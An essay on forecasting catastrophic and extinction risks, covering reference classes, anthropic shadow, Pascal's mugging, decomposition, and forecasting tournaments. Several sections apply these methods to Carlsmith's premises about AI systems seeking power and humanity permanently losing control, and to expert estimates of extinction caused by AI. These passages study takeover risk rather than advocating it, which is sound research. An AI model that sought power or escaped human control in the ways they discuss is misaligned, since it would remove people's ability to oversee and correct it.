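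Someone who expects gradual change is likely to compare AI with past technologies. Steam power, electricity, aviation and computing transformed society, and some of them killed many people, but none came close to killing everyone. They spread over decades, and engineers and governments corrected faults as they appeared. Companies build, sell and repair AI systems too, so it is fair to ask why AI would be an exception. If 100 major technologies have been developed without causing extinction, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of causing it, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%.

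But most of those technologies, such as the bicycle, could never have killed everyone, so their harmless record isn't evidence that a technology that could is safe. If only five technologies were ever powerful enough to threaten humanity, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%, and five cases are far too few for the rule of three. A forecaster therefore can't use past technologies to justify a very low estimate without also explaining why AI will be as easy to correct as they were.

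The argument for using extinct species is that a highly capable AI, unlike a steam engine, might act on goals of its own. The closest precedent would then be the arrival of a more capable species. Humans have wiped out many animal species without meaning to, by hunting them or taking over their land. On this view, humanity could lose out to AI even if nobody built it to do harm.

It is easy to let the outcome influence the choice of reference class. A list of extinct species, for example, includes only cases that ended in extinction. A fair count would start with all the species that encountered humans, including the rats, pigeons and insects that did well. These cases also differ from AI in that no animal designed humans, tested them before release or could switch them off. Even a fair count could help estimate only what would happen to humanity if AI became far more capable than people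 and escaped their control, not how likely AI is to do so. The typical lifespan of a mammal species implies an extinction rate of roughly one in a million per year, but this rate mostly reflects natural dangers and has little to do with AI.

The third answer is that there is no suitable class, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues. The risk depends mostly on whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. Neither question arose with the steam engine or the dodo, so base rates from past technologies and extinctions can't settle them. Mellers and colleagues offer some evidence that people can forecast events that seem unique. The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. But those questions were about things like elections and negotiations, which have closer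 precedents than superintelligence and resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

The third answer, which rejects every reference class, seems right about the central questions, but past cases are still useful. Technologies offer some evidence about how well societies correct dangerous inventions, and species offer some about what could happen if control failed. The estimate has to rest mostly on evidence about AI itself. Rejecting every reference class also doesn't settle the probability. Someone who concludes that the risk must be negligible because it has no precedent is assuming that unprecedented things don't happen. Concluding that it must be fifty-fifty takes an equally large assumption.

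### When a worse outcome really is less likely, or more

Severity sometimes belongs in an estimate. As with asteroids, large events of many other kinds are rarer than small ones in a regular way. Magnitude 7 earthquakes are about a tenth as common as magnitude 6 earthquakes. Researchers often describe such patterns with a power law,

P(size ≥ x) ∝ 1/x^α

where α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose wars that kill at least 10 million people happen once a century. If α is 0.5, wars that kill at least a billion would happen once in 1,000 years. If α is 1, they would happen once in 10,000 years. A modest change in α, which has to come from a small number of large wars, changes the answer tenfold.

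The pattern also holds only while its causes stay the same. A critic discussing *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that countries' capacity to make war has grown, so extrapolating from the sizes of past wars probably gives too low an estimate. The critic adds that major wars last longer than a year, so a model can't treat each year's death toll as an independent draw. Most past wars happened before nuclear weapons existed, and a curve fitted to them may not describe a nuclear war.

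Prevention can make bad outcomes even rarer. Laboratories keep the most dangerous pathogens behind stricter barriers than ordinary bacteria, and nuclear weapons have locks that most weapons lack. Such precautions are evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely only if the forecaster can name the safeguard and has some idea how often it fails. It isn't enough to assume that somebody would stop the catastrophe, because people may not see the danger coming or may disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

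Severity can make a catastrophe more likely when someone wants to do damage. A random equipment failure is no more likely at a dam above a city than at an identical dam above an empty valley, but a saboteur would probably choose the one above the city. Defenders also know which dam matters more, and can guard it better. Suppose saboteurs make ten attempts a year, nine on the well-guarded dam, where 1% succeed, and one on the other, where 10% succeed. There would be an average of 0.09 successful attacks a year on the guarded dam and 0.10 on the other. Nobody could have known from the severity alone that the attackers' preference would almost cancel out the better security.

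### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Counting past events is a poor way to estimate the chance of extinction, since nobody survives one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore understate the frequency of the deadliest natural disasters, such as giant asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only some histories leave anyone to examine the evidence.

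Imagine 1,000 planets with people on them. Each has a 50% chance of suffering some disaster, and the disaster has a 90% chance of killing everyone. About 500 planets are hit, and 450 of those lose all their people. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50 have the disaster in their records. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that it kills everyone, the share of surviving planets with a disaster on record is

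P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

which is about 9% here, although the true chance was 50%. The more lethal the disaster, the larger the gap. If the disaster always killed everyone, every surviving planet would have a clean record, however dangerous the universe was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the unobservable disasters don't bias estimates from the historical record. A simple count shows why he might be right. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone, and 1,000 safe planets, where the chance is 1%. About 500 dangerous planets and 990 safe ones still have people. A survivor who doesn't know which kind she lives on should take her survival as evidence of low risk, because the chance that her planet is a safe one is now about 66%.

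Someone who accepts the original argument will reply that survivors could only find themselves on a planet that survived, so they learn nothing from its survival. The dispute is over whether a person's own existence counts as evidence, and philosophers still disagree about that.

The answer makes little difference to the nuclear estimate. By the superforecasters' figures, only about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would kill everyone, so nearly all of them would leave witnesses. Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, correcting for the missing cases would raise the estimated frequency by less than 2%. The problem matters for disasters that nearly always kill everyone. If the correction is valid, a clean record is less reassuring for those disasters, but fear of extinction is no basis for estimating how likely they are.

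### Should enormous stakes lower the probability?

According to another argument, the severity of a claimed catastrophe is a reason to doubt the claim. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

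The economist Robin Hanson suggested that if the fate of N people depends on one person, very few people can be in that person's position, so before looking at any evidence, the chance of being that person should be at most about 1 in N. A threat to a billion people then starts with a probability of no more than about one in a billion. Multiplying the probability by the number of victims never gives more than about one expected death, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

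In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and points out that if the mugger names a large enough number, no evidence could make him believable. Even if he tore open the sky in front of his victim, she would have to conclude that she was almost certainly mistaken, because a hallucination would still be more likely than his claim. Yudkowsky finds it hard to accept a rule that would leave someone unable to learn the truth, but also hard to do without some such penalty.

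For catastrophes on Earth, the penalty is much easier to overcome. If eight billion lives depend on one person, the penalty is about the same as the odds against correctly calling 33 coin tosses in a row, and ordinary evidence can be strong enough to overcome it. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real. Very few people hold such a position, but he had no reason to doubt that he was on duty at the warning centre.

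More importantly, the penalty applies to one person's influence over many others, and a catastrophe doesn't require anyone to have that influence. If an asteroid threatened the whole planet, eight billion people would be potential victims, and being one of them wouldn't be unusual. Hanson's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt the man who says that five dollars will save everybody, but no reason to doubt that the asteroid is coming.

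### A test for using severity as evidence

Hanson's penalty may or may not be right, but it is an explicit rule for how the number of victims affects the probability. An assessor who lets severity change any estimate should likewise be able to identify a checkable cause or statistical pattern that makes a worse outcome more or less likely. She should also be able to say roughly how large the change is.

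One factory might leak poison towards a city, and another towards empty land. A valve corrodes at the same rate whichever way the wind blows, so the number of people downwind is no reason to change the probability of an accidental leak. If inspectors visit the factory near the city twice as often, a forecaster can look up how many faults inspections catch and lower her estimate. If someone has threatened to attack the city, she can raise her estimate of sabotage. If she finds no such difference between the factories, she should give both the same probability.

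## Breaking the path to catastrophe into steps

When no reference class fits a catastrophe, a forecaster can still ask what would have to happen first. For a factory leak to poison a city, a valve has to fail, the alarm has to miss it, and the wind has to blow towards the houses. She can write down these conditions, estimate the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true, and multiply. For three conditions,

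P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If a valve fails in 10% of years, the alarm misses 10% of failures and the wind blows the wrong way 10% of the time, the chance of a poisoning is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1% a year. Forecasters call this step-by-step method decomposition.

Most of the steps aren't frightening. Anyone can think about how often alarms fail without picturing a dead city, and the factory has maintenance records. If severity added three percentage points to a direct estimate of 0.1%, roughly its effect in the orchard, the estimate would rise to 3.1%. If it instead added three points to each step, the product would be 0.13 × 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.2%. Breaking the path into steps would cut the distortion from a factor of 31 to a factor of about two. This is arithmetic, not an experimental finding, and someone who knows where the steps lead may raise all of them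 by more than three points. An agency could guard against that by giving each step to a different person without revealing what the steps lead to.

The method comes from engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which made the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through what happens if each safety system succeeds or fails. Both suit a reactor because engineers know its parts and can list most of the ways they fail. AI systems operate in open-ended settings, where nobody can make such a list with confidence. The European Union's code of practice asks AI developers to use "state of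 the art" risk models, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known breakdown of AI risk into steps is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how likely it was that AI systems with three properties would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by acquiring power. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true, beside those of two reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo.

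| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 25% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 90% |
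| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Reviewer's or author's overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% |

Two people who put the risk at 5% and 0.5% have little to discuss until they know which steps they disagree on. Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner gave the same answers on incentives, the difficulty of safety, and the chance of trillion-dollar damage. Their tenfold disagreement comes entirely from how soon they expect the AI systems in question to exist, whether they think humanity could regain control, and how bad they think losing control would be.

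Carlsmith also had to explain why a disaster might stop short of the worst outcome. The trillion dollars of damage in one of his premises is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. Going straight from "AI does terrible damage" to "AI takes over" would skip the premise he gave only a 40% chance. He gave the trillion-dollar premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to act as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

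He had limited confidence in the total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for every premise, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't say which premises had changed.

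The original figures are now a historical example of the method, and anyone who reuses the argument has to replace the outdated premises. Treating the first premise as certain would raise the product of the probabilities from 5.1% to 7.9%, and treating the second as certain too would raise it to 9.9%. But the later premises should also change, because if powerful AI arrives decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make it safe.

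### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online explanation of his argument, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. On Silver's figures, his chance should then have been 25% (50% × 50%), but it was 75% on prediction markets.

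Silver knew that the later probabilities had to assume success in the earlier stages, but it is hard to imagine how much those successes would change one's mind. A candidate who had won four times against the odds was probably much stronger than Silver believed and so more likely to win again. The same problem could affect Carlsmith's argument. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies have probably ignored warnings, which suggests that they will also respond badly to what comes next. If that raised the chance of humanity permanently losing power from 40% to 80%, his total would double.

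A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same end. Trump won enough delegates to avoid Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention. Carlsmith accepts this objection and describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 percentage points above the product of his own probabilities, so he evidently thought the premises left out much more.

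The third problem is that the result depends on how many steps are listed. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps usually lowers the overall probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Listing steps is meant to correct estimates inflated by fear, but it has a downward bias of its own.

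Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics "ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, considered other routes to revival and judged them negligible, and wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failing, which he later corrected. He also pointed out that businesses successfully predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each stage of a purchase. That is good evidence for decomposition when a company can count thousands of customers at every stage, but weaker evidence for using it on catastrophes, where the forecaster has to guess most of the numbers.

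The argument resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about extinction from AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways in which humanity might escape: never building superintelligent agents (10%), getting safe ones by default (70%), making them safe with better methods (70%), shutting them down after a near miss (60%), or finding that they can't overpower us (20%). The chance that all five fail is

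0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that saying so isn't enough. Harms thought the five stages left out a single rogue system among many safe ones and a gradual loss of control through competition. They also left out deliberate misuse of AI, which the blogger had separately put at 8%. If the two figures don't overlap, the 2.6% covers only about a quarter of the total risk he estimated.

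Harms also showed that breaking a forecast into steps can exaggerate a danger. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in each of 100 years. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2093 might consider 99% a cautious estimate of the chance of surviving that year. If she uses 99% for every year, the chance of disaster over the century comes to 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar error, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an event. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and an anxious forecaster can keep raising that estimate by adding more routes.

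So the direction of the bias depends on how the forecaster words the argument. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong and each has an 80% chance, its probability is 33%. If survival requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought survival was the outcome that needed a chain of successes. Writing the argument both ways is a quick check. Carlsmith did this, and also cut his six premises to three, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5%. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent with one another, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure.

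### Alex Bates's 1.6%

Disagreement about every step creates another problem, because a high answer at one step can't offset a low answer at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves the total unchanged. Alex Bates, a health economist, based a 2022 essay contest entry on this fact. Bates asked 42 readers of three online forums to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument without the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave about 19%.

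Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer for each step, not necessarily the same person's each time, and multiply the answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, about half the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates converted each product p to odds of p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back to a probability, which gave 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

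Critics disputed Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds. Suppose a person thinks she is equally likely to live in a world with a 50% risk or one with a 0.1% risk. Her probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 25%, because she has an even chance of facing the 50% risk. The geometric mean of odds gives only 3%. This method has done better than the ordinary average in some tests of combining different people's forecasts, but Bates applied it to possible worlds.

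They also objected to mixing different people's answers across steps. If one expert says 10% at each of six steps and another says 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. If she instead picks each step's number at random from one expert or the other, the products average only 2.6%. Picking this way treats the experts' disagreements at the six steps as independent, when they probably come from one underlying difference in how the two see the world. Bates called this the strongest objection and recalculated the survey with each person's answers kept together.

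| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average. Neither choice involved new evidence about AI, and the 1.6% is a poor summary even of what these 42 people believed. Bates's more useful point is that an average can hide a split between very safe and very dangerous possibilities. If this one does, it is worth looking for evidence about which is real.

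### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to look for such evidence. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with a long-range question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and asks which earlier events would most change a forecaster's answer. These events don't have to be steps on the way to extinction. If one doesn't happen, the forecaster lowers her estimate, but not necessarily to zero, so the method leaves room for routes she hasn't thought of.

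Her answers do have to fit together. Suppose she puts extinction at 2%, and thinks some warning event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would raise her estimate to 6%, its absence should lower it to 1%, because

(0.20 × 6%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 2%

If she had given the event a 50% chance, that branch alone would have contributed 3%, more than her total. In its survey, the institute checked for this contradiction and asked people to revise their answers when it found one. An event is informative if it is fairly likely and would change the estimate a lot. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening barely helps her decide what to watch for.

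The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the events they suggested into 75 questions with precise conditions. The questions they tested that were due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. Both superforecasters and experts got the most information from one of these, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. If this happened, sceptical superforecasters would raise their average estimate of extinction about 13-fold, from 0.25% to 3.4%, and concerned experts would roughly double theirs, from 16.8% to 32%.

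Even after such an event, the two groups would remain far apart. The numbers also come from very few people. The survey included eight superforecasters, and only four to six experts answered each question, so one person with strong views could move a question up the ranking. Nobody knows whether forecasters will change their minds as much as they predict, and Silver's experience suggests that they may change them more. But writing down the expected change in advance helps forecasters resist fear. When an alarming event happens, a forecaster who said years earlier that it would raise her estimate from 2% to 6% has a reason to ask why she now feels like saying 40%.

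### When the argument itself may be wrong

Conditional probabilities also underlie the correction for flawed arguments, which raised a calculated risk of one in a billion to about one in a million in the example from Ord and colleagues. To judge how likely a flaw is, they look separately at an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out heating from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen. Calculation errors happen even when lives depend on the result. Hospital staff, for example, give patients the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time.

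Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the limit they calculated for the risk.

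The argument did contain an error. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would have been alive to observe it if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for the error, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that there is a danger.

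A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva depended less on any single argument. It first argued that any tiny black holes the machine produced would evaporate. It then argued that any that survived would probably keep their electric charge. They would have to lose it to be dangerous on Earth yet harmless when produced by cosmic rays. Third, it argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The study would be wrong about safety only if all three arguments failed.

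The stakes determine how much of this checking is worthwhile. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The designers of a machine that could kill at most ten people are just as likely to have made a mistake in their calculations, but that machine would stay within the same limit even if an accident were certain.

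Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but the same is true of holding on to it. With no plausible mechanism on either side, the two possibilities cancel out.

The correction matters most when multiplying many probabilities gives a very small one. The philosopher David Thorstad, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, assigned probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5% to two of the premises. His overall estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate. For someone whose estimate was already 5%, a 1% chance of a mistake would add less than one percentage point, even if catastrophe were certain in that case.

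## Asking for the number and testing the forecasters

Thorstad reached one in five million by multiplying. Hardly anyone would give a number that small if asked directly for the chance of human extinction, and people's answers depend partly on how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to collect such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

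Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the AI results reverses these figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so there must have been 89 superforecasters, not 80.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the design in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The team had found that earlier writers used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction, so it spent about six months on definitions. The forecasting then took place in four stages:

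1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that each contained both kinds of forecaster.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members revised once more.

Participants also had to explain their numbers, and wrote more than five million words. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, says that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

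The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful. Because rewarding accuracy about 2100 was impractical, participants gave their own long-range forecasts without payment, but could earn money by predicting what other participants would say.

The table gives the median forecasts at the end. For AI and nuclear war, the expert column covers only specialists in that field.

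| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

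All the extinction rows describe an equally severe outcome, yet the experts' figure for AI is 750 times their figure for asteroids and the like. If the horror of extinction had added even a tenth of a percentage point to every estimate, the last row could not be as low as 0.004%. So these forecasters did not add a fixed amount to the probability of every terrible outcome, though a simple reading of the orchard experiments might suggest that they would.

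Severity could still have affected the AI figures. Both groups can consult the record of past asteroid impacts, which keeps the range of plausible answers narrow. AI has no such record, so the range is wider, and on the asymmetric-loss account this leaves room for a cautious person to guess high. That would explain why the two groups agree about asteroids but not about AI. A simpler possible explanation is that AI experts know something about AI that superforecasters don't.

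People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may overestimate the likelihood of frightening outcomes in general, or they may believe that governments handle emergencies badly or that AI will make the other dangers worse. Karger thinks we can't tell from the data whether these people are too pessimistic or correctly believe that the risks are connected.

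Few forecasters changed their minds over four months of argument. The AI experts' median for extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times higher. Karger hesitates to attribute even this change to persuasion, because AI was in the news at the time and many people had dropped out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

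The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider preventing extinction a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' median. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than most.

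### One survey, two very different answers

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. When they answered in percentages, the graduates' median forecast was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that he might as well have asked random people on the internet.

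The organisers then gave the same group a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People had to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
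|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, 5% means 400 million expected deaths and 1 in 15 million means about 530. The outcome was equally severe both times, so severity can't explain the change. The new form changed these estimates by a factor of several hundred thousand, whereas the orchard experiments moved estimates by a few percentage points.

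We can't tell from the survey what caused the change, because the second form differed in both its format and its examples. The format could matter because few people would think of typing 0.0000067%, which is 1 in 15 million as a percentage. People also generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 guide to presenting numbers. Someone might therefore express the same amount of worry with a smaller probability when writing it as "1 in X".

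The list of examples, which ran from coin tosses to future presidents, could also have had the same effect by making answers in the millions seem normal. When the organisers removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything you can name".

People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign new volunteers to four groups. Each group would answer once, either in percentages or as "1 in X", and either with or without examples. A commenter on the tournament announcement suggested another version, in which one group sees rare events in percentages and another sees common events as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

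The smaller answer is probably too low, which is a reason to doubt that it shows what people really think once they understand small numbers. The natural extinction rate for mammal species is roughly one in a million per year, or about 1 in 13,000 over the rest of the century. The graduates' second answer was more than a thousand times smaller, even though it was supposed to include AI, nuclear war and engineered viruses as well.

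More likely, most of them had no particular number in mind. They thought extinction was unlikely and looked for a figure to express this, and the form influenced which figure seemed suitable. Karger gives an example from a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction.

She said she had to be an optimist about it, and then put the probability at about 15%. Someone else who called themselves an optimist might have given a probability of one in a million.

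Estimates of small probabilities can also be too high for a reason unrelated to dread. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an end-of-scale effect, a term from Baron and colleagues (2014). If a person's considered view is 0.1%, a careless answer can be too high by many percentage points but too low by at most a tenth of a point. Errors therefore raise the average estimate, whether the event is a rare card hand or the end of the world. Showing that severity caused a high extinction estimate would require a comparison with a harmless event of similar rarity, which the survey didn't include.

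In the 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute hadn't yet tested whether the new form would also change the answers of experts or superforecasters, and it appears to have published no such test since. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect than on the public, because many of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The tournament offers some support for this, since superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030, and so were evidently willing to type several zeros. But a commenter replied to the employee that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could transform the estimates.

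Examples don't always lower an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can test ways of asking about rare events on questions like this one, where they know the answer, before using the best ones to ask about extinction.

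### Why scoring rules barely punish exaggeration

For ordinary questions, forecasters learn from being wrong. A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, and the most common one uses the squared error,

(p − x)²

where p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The table compares two people whose forecasts of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred.

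| Forecast | Squared error if nothing happens | Squared error if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 |

If nothing happens, both forecasters get an almost perfect score. If the catastrophe happens, both do terribly, and the one who gave it a probability a hundred times higher gets hardly any credit.

The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. But the incentive is very weak for rare events. If she believes 0.01% and reports 1%, her expected error rises by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. It would rise by the same amount if she said that a fair coin had a 51% chance of landing heads. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate a hundredfold to sound the alarm, or report 0.01% when she believes 1% to avoid looking foolish, with almost no effect on her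 expected score.

A logarithmic rule is stricter. Its penalty is −ln(p) when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't, so the same exaggeration adds as much to the average penalty as giving the coin a 57% chance of heads. But no scoring rule can make up for a lack of cases. By the rule of three, discrediting a forecast of 1% would take about 300 unrelated events, none of which happened, and a forecast of 0.01% would take 30,000.

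Extinction makes the problem worse, because nobody could collect a bonus for predicting it. A forecaster who cared only about money would therefore answer 0%, whatever she believed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concluded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback comes slowly.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

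The organisers' substitute was reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. Each participant gave her own probability of, say, extinction from AI, and then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers without seeing them. If she expected both groups to be well informed and careful, her best strategy was to work through the evidence as they would.

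Karger and his colleagues had tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group of 500 for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave a third neither incentive. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the third.

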